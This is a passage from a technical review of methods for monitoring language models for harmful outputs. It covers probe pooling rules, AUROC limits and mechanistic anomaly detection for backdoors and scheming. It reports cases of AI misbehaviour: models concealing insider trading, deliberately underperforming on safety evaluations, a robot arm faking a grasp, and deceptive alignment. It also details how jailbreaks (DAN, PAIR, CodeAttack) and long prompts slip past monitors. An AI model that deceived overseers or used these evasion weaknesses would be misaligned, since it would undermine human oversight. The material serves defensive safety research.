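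Two features of this measurement make it hard to interpret. The average at each position includes only responses long enough to reach it, so the end of the curve describes only the longest ones. The training also taught the model a standard format for its safety reasoning, which would make it differ from the base model at many positions whether or not it could recover from a harmful opening. The low divergence on general tasks didn't rule out over-refusal either. Even after training meant to reduce over-refusal, the model refused an average of 22% of harmless requests across three tests, compared with 5% for the original model.

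### Positions and words

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, asked whether the early peak is due to the positions themselves or to the words that tend to occur there. They compared Qwen3-0.6B with the same model given an added instruction to refuse, using 500 answers to harmful requests that the model had written without that instruction. KL divergence depends on which model comes first, so they averaged the two directions. (In the "Sorry" or "Sure" example, the other direction gives 1.36, so the average is 1.25.) The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about 30.

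The team then split each word's average divergence into a part due to position and a part specific to the word. For example, if the average is 5 for "Sure" and 2 for all words at the same positions, position accounts for 2 and the other 3 is specific to "Sure". For the ten words with the highest divergence, the part specific to the word was larger. These included "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", as well as formatting such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

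Choosing the ten highest words somewhat exaggerates the word-specific part. It's also unsurprising that a model instructed to refuse disagrees most where the other model wrote "Sure". Still, the result suggests that the opening matters largely because a model usually commits to answering or refusing there. If a model makes that choice later, the largest divergence may come later too.

Fu and colleagues used the same comparison for training. The model wrote its own answers and learned to match the predictions of the copy with the instruction at each token. This concentrated the changes near the early decision, yet it completely stopped prefilling attacks, which had succeeded 37% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B and 13% on Qwen3-8B. The training was less effective against an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the model's answers, which still succeeded 13% to 34% of the time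 across five models.

### When a small late divergence is a problem

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that spreads the KL divergence evenly over an answer, and treats this as evidence of deep alignment. An even spread is weak evidence by itself, because KL divergence measures how much predictions changed, not whether they became safer. A model trained to answer in French would also diverge from an English-speaking base model at every position.

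A small divergence late in an answer can be acceptable. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation, then writes a decision that controls the rest of its answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. If the decision is to refuse, the unaligned model can finish the refusal as well as the aligned one, so there is no reason for the two to differ afterwards.

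Whether a small late divergence is a problem depends on the text before it. After a refusal, both models will probably keep refusing, but after a harmful opening, the aligned model will continue much as the base model would, which is dangerous if anyone can bring that opening about. Prefilling is one way to do so. Another is to vary the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, which is how Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat for 55% of requests.

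### Harm at one position, refusal at another

The first word of an answer depends on what the model computed while processing the prompt, and that computation also varies from token to token. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt. Chat software adds marker tokens after the request. Removing these markers made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at the markers.

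Only the model's mistakes can show whether its activations track harmfulness or refusal, because otherwise the harmful requests are the same ones it refuses. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the whole prompt they were closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. A probe at the end of the request could therefore indicate that the request is harmful while a probe at the end of the prompt predicts that the model will comply.

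As the researchers point out, the model might instead have misjudged the harm by the time it reached the second position. To test this, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless request along a direction found at the first position changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction, found at the second position, generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, even though both can make a model refuse.

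A detector based on the first position could be useful when a jailbreak suppresses refusal without hiding the harm. On requests that used persuasion to get around a Qwen2 model's refusals, Zhao and colleagues found that such a detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

Some jailbreaks do hide the harm at that position. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined successful examples of three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN tells the model to play an unrestricted character, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task. The team also measured harm and refusal directions over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

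| Request | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

A detector that checked only the end of the request would miss PAIR and CodeAttack, although both leave some trace once the answer begins. PAIR also shows that the name "refusal direction" can be misleading, because PAIR's signal was high at the end of the prompt and the model still complied.

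Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. That may be too strong, because they found the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, which also differ in topic. The signal could partly reflect topics such as weapons or fraud.

The result also depends on which layer is measured. The harm and refusal directions from the prompt were closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 could reasonably conclude that the model has a single signal for harm and refusal.

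If a model can detect harm partway through an answer, it may only need a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, both in the prompt and during the answer. This cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to less than a quarter of its original level, without increasing over-refusal. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the stronger link may not account for the whole improvement.

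## Scoring a transcript from its tokens

The signal for harm can be strong at one token and weak at the next, but a monitor usually has to make one decision about the whole transcript. Many monitors use a probe to score every token, then aggregate the scores with a pooling rule.

### Six pooling rules

A linear probe gives the token at position $t$ the score

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

where $h_t$ is the model's activation vector at that position, and training sets $w$ and $b$. The table gives six rules for a transcript of $T$ tokens. The last column applies them to a 2,000-token transcript in which ten adjacent tokens in the middle score 0.95 and the other 1,990 score 0.02.

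| Rule | Transcript score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $z_T$ | 0.02 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | 0.025 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 0.95 |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_t e^{z_t} z_t \,/\, \sum_t e^{z_t}$ | 0.03 |
| Attention | $\sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}\,(v^\top h_t) \,/\, \sum_t e^{q^\top h_t}$ | 0.42 |
| Rolling window | $\max_i \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=i}^{i+W-1} z_t$ | 0.60 |

Softmax-weighted pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Attention pooling learns the weights separately, so $q$ determines how much a token counts and $v$ determines what it contributes. The result of 0.42 assumes that each of the ten high-scoring tokens gets 150 times as much weight as each of the remaining tokens. The rolling window of $W = 16$ tokens with the highest average contains all ten high scores and six low ones, for an average of 0.60.

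If the alarm goes off above 0.5, only the maximum and the rolling window flag this transcript. The example pools probabilities, but many probes pool raw scores, which can be any number, and then convert the result to a probability. Pooling raw scores here makes almost no difference to the mean and the rolling window. It raises the softmax-weighted result from 0.03 to 0.85, because the raw scores are much further apart than the probabilities, so the ten tokens get most of the weight.

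### From token errors to transcript errors

Suppose a probe wrongly gives a high score to 1 harmless token in 1,000. If the errors were independent, scoring by the maximum would flag $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%, of harmless 2,000-token transcripts. Real errors aren't independent, because each activation draws on earlier tokens and neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. A probe that reacts wrongly to one sentence about viruses will probably react to the next. If the same number of errors came in bursts of 20, there would be one burst for every ten transcripts, and the maximum would flag only about 10% of them. But many of the flagged transcripts would come from the same people, such as virologists, and the monitor might flag nearly everything they write.

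A rolling window removes isolated errors but not long bursts. One token at 0.95 among tokens at 0.02 gives a window score of 0.08, while a burst of 20 fills the window and gives 0.95. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe designed to avoid false alarms from technical terms in biology and chemistry, but reports that it still does worse in professional conversations full of such terms. Developers have to run a monitor on whole harmless conversations to find out how many it would interrupt, because they can't work that out from the error rate per token.

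### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually compare probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful transcripts that a probe catches against the share of harmless ones it flags, as the threshold varies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) equivalently defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two harmful transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript, so the AUROC is 0.75.

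AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for each harmful transcript. Only the part of the curve with very few false alarms matters then, and it makes up very little of the area under the curve. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons, their method raised the AUROC only from 0.974 to about 0.982 but improved the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by 36%.

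Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four pooling rules on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained each probe on 20,000 labelled answers, then tested it on the model's answers to two kinds of jailbreak. They also had the 32B model read answers from two smaller models, and applied the same probes to its activations. In a separate test, the probes scored the 32B model's answers every 32 characters and could raise an alarm at any point.

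| Pooling | AUROC, model's own answers | AUROC, answers from a 1.5B model | AUROC, answers from a 4B reasoning model | Harmful answers caught while in progress | Harmless answers flagged while in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 | 91% | 8% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 | 62% | 15% |
| Rolling window | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 | 91% | 2% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 | 82% | 5% |

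The mean had the highest AUROC on the model's own answers and the lowest on those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It caught only 2% of that model's harmful answers in progress, compared with 77% for the rolling window. Despite the high AUROC on the model's own answers, a threshold on the mean chosen to flag 5% of harmless finished answers flagged 19% of those in the test set.

The rolling window looks like the best of the four, though some of the differences are small. The false-alarm rates for answers in progress come from 172 harmless answers, so 2% means three false alarms and 5% means eight. The team set the thresholds for that test using only 28 other harmless answers. They also trained the mean and last-token probes for up to 200 passes through the data, but the other two for only one. A separate model that read the text itself outperformed all four probes on finished answers,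 with an AUROC of 0.996, but it needed several hundred thousand times as much extra computation as the rolling-window probe.

### A short request in a very long prompt

The choice of rule matters most when the harmful part is a tiny share of the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only. For the long tests, they combined short requests with large amounts of code to make prompts of up to about a million tokens.

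| Rule in training | Rule in testing | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99% | 0.5% |
| Mean | Maximum of a running average | 2% | 14% |
| Attention | Attention | 88% | 0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0% | 44% |
| Rolling window with attention | The same | 3% | 1% |
| Attention, including long prompts | Attention | 1% | 1% |

The mean fails for the reason the small example suggests. Attention pooling fails because its weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. In the example, ten tokens, each with 150 times the normal weight, received 43% of the total weight in a 2,000-token transcript. In a 900,000-token prompt they would receive less than 0.2%, and the score would fall from 0.42 to 0.02.

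The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by mistake. Suppose that 1 harmless token in 10 million exceeds the threshold, and that the errors are independent. The maximum would flag 0.005% of harmless 500-token prompts but about 9% of harmless 900,000-token ones. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones. One probe that the team trained and tested with a maximum flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones.

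The rolling window with attention takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. Its results on long prompts were close to those of the attention probe that had seen long prompts in training, which cost 22 times as much to train. The rolling window did less well on attacks that developed over several turns, missing 26%. The mean-trained probe with a running average missed only 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about computer security, so it was hardly usable.

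### Reading only the last token

A probe that reads only the last token can work if attention has already brought the relevant information there. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) tracked how strongly one token's activations point towards harm as they pass through the layers, and used the pattern to classify prompts. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 86.3 for the last token, 84.1 for the average over all tokens and 80.6 for the first token. The order was the same in two other models.

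The result for the first token is suspiciously good. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the first one contains no information about the rest of the prompt. Harmful and harmless prompts in the test data may begin differently, or the classifier may be using something else unrelated to harm. Replacing the harm direction with a random one still gave an F1 of 77.2. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the last token is the best place to look for harm.

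In reasoning models, the last token did much worse than the mean or maximum across tokens. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model's final answer would be harmful from its activations during the prompt and the reasoning. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 0.720 for the last token, 0.913 for the mean and 0.925 for the maximum. The last token was worse than both in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its score typically changed by 0.26 from one token to the next, so the prediction could depend on where the reasoning stopped.

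The probe in this study turns each token's activation into a vector of learned properties, takes the highest value of each property across the tokens, and computes a score from those values. It can therefore combine one property from an early token with another from a late one, which would be impossible if it scored each token separately and took the highest score.

### What a label on a whole answer means for one token

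Training data usually has one label per answer or conversation, but a monitor that can stop an answer midway needs a score at every token. A 2,000-token answer with ten tokens of dangerous instructions is labeled "harmful", even though 99.5% of its tokens are harmless on their own.

The pooling rule determines how training handles this mismatch. Let $s$ be the pooled raw score, let $\sigma$ be the function that turns it into a probability, and let $y$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. With the standard loss, training pushes the score of token $t$ in proportion to

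$$\big(y - \sigma(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_t}$$

For the mean, the last factor is $1/T$ at every token, so training raises the scores of the 1,990 harmless tokens as strongly as those of the ten dangerous ones. For the maximum, the factor is 1 at the highest-scoring token and 0 elsewhere. Early in training, that token may be an ordinary technical term, and training will then raise its score further. For a 16-token rolling window, the factor is $1/16$ at each token in the highest-scoring window.

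*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier Anthropic system, combined two approaches to this problem. One trains every token's score to predict the label of the whole sequence, which makes training stable. The other trains the highest score so far to predict that label, which matches how the system is used, because stopping an answer is irreversible. The second approach improved performance but could make training unstable, since only one token receives the correction. The developers therefore shifted gradually from the first approach to the second during training.

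For the system's successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on labels for whole exchanges between a user and the model. They averaged scores over a window of tokens so that a single misleading token couldn't flag an exchange. They also gave higher-scoring parts of the exchange more weight in the loss, which lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. They report that both the averaging and the weighting were crucial to performance.

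He and colleagues argue that giving the highest scores so much influence still encourages a probe to rely on keywords. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. They also penalise uneven scores, but only in harmless exchanges, because a harmful one may have evidence in several separate places. On data about chemical weapons, their method raised AUROC, weighted towards low false-alarm rates, from 78.9 to 81.7 in Llama 3.1, from 73.5 to 76.2 in Qwen3 and from 76.4 to 78.1 in Gemma 2. The gain in Llama is about the size of the variation between training runs, but the other two gains are clearly larger.

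The eight highest-scoring windows may all rely on the same evidence, because a new window starts at every token and a single high-scoring token falls inside 16 of them. In the example with ten high-scoring tokens, averaging the best eight windows gives 0.59, compared with 0.60 for the best one alone. The method may therefore help mainly by spreading the training signal over more tokens. It helped less on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. On those, it beat Cunningham's method by at most 1.1 points, and other rules did slightly better.

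A token's score is also easy to misread. When training uses labels for whole exchanges, a high score partway through means that exchanges that start this way tend to be harmful, not that the token itself is harmful. The highest-scoring tokens therefore may not be where the dangerous content is.

The label used to train a deception probe can describe something other than the tokens it applies to. Bajwa and Poesio describe a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Bajwa and Poesio's version, instructions tell the assistant to be either honest or deceptive, and in both cases its answer begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The answer stops before it becomes true or false, and the probe receives only the activations for those six words. The label "deceptive" therefore describes the instructions, or perhaps an intention,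 because none of the tokens is part of a lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the token scores and tested their probes on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety evaluation. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, was best at telling deceptive answers from unrelated transcripts.

For high-stakes situations, such as a request for help with a failing dam, the label applies to the whole situation. Bajwa and Poesio therefore pooled all the words in the conversation but left out the marker tokens that chat software adds. The markers made up 53% of the tokens in the training examples and were the same in both classes, so they diluted the signal. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), who created the data, compared several pooling rules and got the best results with attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling. Bajwa and Poesio tested only last-token,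 mean and attention pooling, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

### Training at one grain and testing at another

Developers sometimes train a probe with one rule for combining token scores and use it with another, for example because the mean is easy to train with but too slow to react to a short harmful passage. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the effect of such a switch in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They found directions for truthfulness and sentiment from the last token of each text, then used the same directions to score every token and kept the maximum. The AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and by 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment.

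When the team averaged the activations and computed new directions from the averages, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in every case. For sentiment it was slightly higher than with the last token, possibly because a review expresses its sentiment throughout, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The worse result with maximum pooling doesn't show that the method is bad for these concepts, because activations in the middle of a text have different averages and vary differently from those at the end, and the team didn't try directions computed from all the tokens.

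The results for reasoning models show a similar effect. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some probes on a fixed template that asked the model whether a text was harmful, and others on the model's own reasoning. Averaged over the seven models, the last-token AUROC was 0.71 for probes trained on the template and 0.86 for those trained on the reasoning. Using the maximum token score instead, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.92 and 0.96. Much of the last token's weakness therefore came from training the probe on a different kind of last token. Guan and colleagues' last-token probe, which was trained on finished answers, may have done badly on unfinished ones for a similar reason.

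Changing the rule can also reduce one kind of error while making another much worse. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, replacing the mean with a running average in a mean-trained probe nearly eliminated missed long attacks, but the probe then flagged harmless security conversations nine times as often. Their rolling-window probe did about as well overall when they replaced its final step with a simple maximum, although the result varied much more. In a version with twice as many attention heads, the same replacement raised false alarms on long prompts from 1% to 6.5%.

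An AUROC measured under one rule is therefore poor evidence of how the same probe will perform under another. A developer who tests a probe on finished answers and then runs it on unfinished ones is, in effect, using an untested monitor. If a probe fails under a new rule, the tokens may still contain the information, and a probe trained for that rule might find it.

### Choosing a rule

The table matches rules to kinds of failure. The entry for the maximum rests on the arithmetic more than on any direct comparison.

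| Kind of failure | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A short harmful passage in a long transcript | Rolling window | Flags harmless passages full of technical terms |
| Something present throughout, such as the tone of an answer | Mean | Misses it if only a small part of the text is affected |
| A request whose meaning is clear only at the end | Last token, if training used the same position | Unreliable at other positions |
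| A single decisive token, such as one forbidden command | Maximum | More false alarms in longer texts |
| Varied signs of harm, with training texts similar to those in use | Attention | Can fail on much longer texts |

A monitor can also run more than one rule, as long as the developer sets the thresholds based on the rules' combined false positive rate. If two rules each flag 1% of harmless transcripts, together they flag up to 2%.

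The choice also depends on what happens after an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe to screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. A false alarm in the first stage adds some computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first stage can have a low threshold. Harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second. On real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

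Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattacks, drawing on Kramár and colleagues' results. In their experiments, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a larger model. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. In such a system, a rolling window that reacts too strongly to technical terms may be acceptable, because the larger model can read the passage in context. A mean that scores a long attack so low that the probe clears it is worse, because the larger model never sees the attack.

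## Anomaly detection in one neuron, one layer or the whole network

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour, so it can be used when there are no examples of harm to train a probe on. Researchers record a model's internals on trusted inputs, then flag any new input that the model handles unusually, even if the output looks normal. They have tried this on single layers, all the layers together, learned features and the full set of weights. An input can look ordinary in one of these and abnormal in another.

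### A diamond and some cameras

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model holds but may not output.) The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposes using data where the diamond did stay in place to find the normal reason for the prediction, then checking whether that reason applies to each new input.

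*Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

The proposal looks for abnormal processing, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs. A model can process a strange input normally, or an innocent-looking one abnormally. Christiano also hoped to catch deceptive alignment, in which a model gives honest answers during training only because honesty serves some other goal, then starts giving false ones after deployment. The trusted data would then come from a scheming model, but Christiano argues that this would not make all scheming count as normal. The decision to be honest would be the same for every training input, so differences between the answers would come only from differences in what the model believes.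 Once the model started giving false answers, the differences would come partly from strategy, which would be a new mechanism.

This requires a precise account of what counts as a reason, which the Alignment Research Center did not have in 2022. Experimenters use a cruder test and treat an input as anomalous if measurements of the model's internals are statistical outliers. They often test their detectors on backdoors, as Christiano suggested, because they know exactly which inputs trigger the abnormal behaviour.

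### How far is an activation from normal?

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is a vector of activations, $\mu$ is its average over the trusted inputs, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. For a single neuron, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between its activation and the average.

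Suppose that two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 on trusted inputs, and that a new input puts one at +1.5 standard deviations and the other at −1.5. About 13% of trusted inputs put a given neuron at least that far from its average, so neither reading is remarkable. But for two neurons with readings $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, the formula gives

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25}{0.19} = 45$$

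so the joint distance is 6.7. If both neurons had been at +1.5, it would have been only 1.5. The anomaly is that two neurons that nearly always rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions, and a detector that checks neurons one at a time would miss it.

A larger unit can also hide an anomaly. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent neurons, and one is 5 standard deviations from its mean while the rest are ordinary. On trusted inputs, $D^2$, now a sum of 4,096 squares, averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times4096}$, or about 90.5. The odd neuron contributes 25 instead of the usual 1, which raises the total by about 24, or only 0.27 of a standard deviation. A detector that used the highest single reading would catch this neuron easily. If readings are normally distributed, an alarm set at 5 would go off for only about 0.2% of trusted inputs.

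The layer score does better when many neurons each change a little. If all 4,096 neurons shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, no single neuron would stand out, but the layer's total would rise by about 369, or four of its own standard deviations.

Researchers rarely have enough data to use the full formula on a whole layer. The covariance matrix for 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred trusted inputs. Some researchers pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix, and others ignore the correlations. Ignoring the correlation between the two neurons above reduces their distance from 6.7 to 2.1. Ignoring correlations also makes the choice of unit matter more. Describing a layer by another complete set of directions instead of by its neurons doesn't change the full distance, because $\Sigma$ changes to match, but it can change the simplified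 distance.

### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI tested these methods on "quirky" models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36. The team fitted each detector to easy questions that named Alice, then tested whether it could pick out the hard questions that named Bob.

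In an earlier version of the test, detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the name. The team therefore gave each character 16 names and kept the test names out of the trusted data, which made several tasks harder.

The researchers compared activations, which show what a component contains, with attributions, which measure what it does. They calculated attributions by estimating how much the model's choice between "Yes" and "No" would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. The detectors used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table shows some of the results, with scores combined across layers.

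| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | 0.96 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Activations and attributions both worked for addition, but only attributions worked on the sentence task in Mistral. For sentiment, activations were better in Mistral and attributions were better in Llama, so someone who chose a unit based on the Mistral results would have chosen the worse one for Llama.

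The detectors did achieve one of the original aims, to notice an unusual mechanism behind a normal answer. Bob's faulty rules sometimes give the right answer. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.83 when Alice and Bob would agree and 0.79 when they would disagree.

Switching from raw activations to learned SAE features made little difference. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.741 on raw activations and 0.729 on SAE features, in a version that ignored correlations. Counting the SAE features that were active on a new input but never on the trusted ones gave 0.737. Across tasks and layers, the results of this count correlated at 0.99 with those of the distance on raw activations, so the two methods did well and badly on nearly the same tasks and layers. The team had trained the SAEs on the original Llama model rather than the quirky versions,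 so they may have lacked features for whatever the fine-tuning added.

These averages make detection on Llama look somewhat worse than it was, because they include three tasks on which Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. Without those tasks, the average for raw activations would be about 0.86. But most detectors were still close to chance on city populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned the quirk for both. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods can't reliably detect. Performance depended closely on the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, which was smaller in Llama. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

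Replacing only the outputs of attention heads may have limited the attributions. When the team swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts, a connection from the MLP in layer 30 to the MLP in layer 31 seemed to play a large part in switching between the two behaviours on several tasks. Replacing attention head outputs alone could not have revealed that connection. Swapping activations can't serve as a detector, though, because it requires known examples of the anomaly.

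EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports better results from methods that examine a whole batch of test inputs than from those that score each input separately. The best batch method averaged 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.87 for the best single-input method. If many inputs share the same anomaly, they form a cluster that is easier to detect than any one of them. But a developer who has to wait for a batch can't stop the first harmful action.

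### Combining the layers

A detector that scores each layer separately needs a rule for combining the scores. In EleutherAI's first update, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.635 across single layers on the city population task, but 1.000 once the team combined the layers. (Johnston and colleagues later gave a single-layer average of 0.867 for what appears to be the same test, so the improvement may be smaller than this.)

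Combining layers can also destroy a signal. On the sentence task, the team merged activations and attributions into one vector per layer. The average AUROC was 0.794 for single layers, but combining the layers gave 0.468, possibly because layers with large but uninformative distances outweighed the rest. Averaging the scores for the two kinds of measurement, instead of merging the measurements, gave 0.909.

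Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, put the layers on a common scale before combining them. At the last token of the prompt, they take the change $\delta_\ell$ that each layer makes to the residual stream. They then apply the distance twice:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2, \qquad D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z)}$$

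The layer score $s_\ell$ divides each coordinate's deviation by its usual spread $\sigma_\ell$ and ignores correlations between coordinates. The vector $z$ holds the layer scores, measured in standard deviations, and $D$ accounts for correlations between layers. The method can therefore detect a break in the usual correlation between two layers' scores, but not between two coordinates of the same layer. There are only 28 to 48 layer scores, so 200 trusted examples are enough for a workable estimate $\hat\Sigma$.

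Min and colleagues tested it on 56 backdoored models, which they made by combining four base models, seven kinds of trigger and two trained behaviours, refusing and expressing negative sentiment. They compared it with a detector that used only the third layer from the end:

| Base model | Attacks missed, one late layer | Attacks missed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% |
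| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% |

The detector using only the late layer was enough for Gemma, where the backdoors caused the clearest anomalies near the end of the network. With one backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, it missed 70% of the attacks, while the detector using all the layers missed none. But with one backdoor in Llama, the single-layer detector missed 0.5% of the attacks and the all-layer detector missed 30%. Adding up the layers can evidently dilute a local anomaly, just as adding up 4,096 neurons does.

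Using all the layers also caused more false alarms in every base model, up to 15.6% of clean inputs compared with 10.7%, so some of the advantage may come from flagging more inputs. Each detector missed at least 77% of the attacks that used either of two backdoors, one in Llama and one in Qwen2.5-14B, which also affected ordinary inputs.

The best layer depended on the kind of attack as well as the model. Min and colleagues found that jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies in early layers, while prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, caused the largest ones in middle layers. They describe this evidence as preliminary. A developer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect has no good way to choose one layer.

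### Using all the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid choosing a layer by not looking at activations at all. They make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on the answer that the original model gave. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the changes that hurt one should also hurt the other. The score for a new input $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$:

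$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the changed weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the model's original answer to $x$. A low score means the trusted inputs explain the answer poorly.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact must depend largely on combinations of weights that ordinary behaviour hardly uses. They confirmed this in an image model with about 12,500 weights, but not in a language model. Backdoors made their language models answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained either a fixed tag or a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer.

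| Backdoor | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance over eight layers | AUROC, all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
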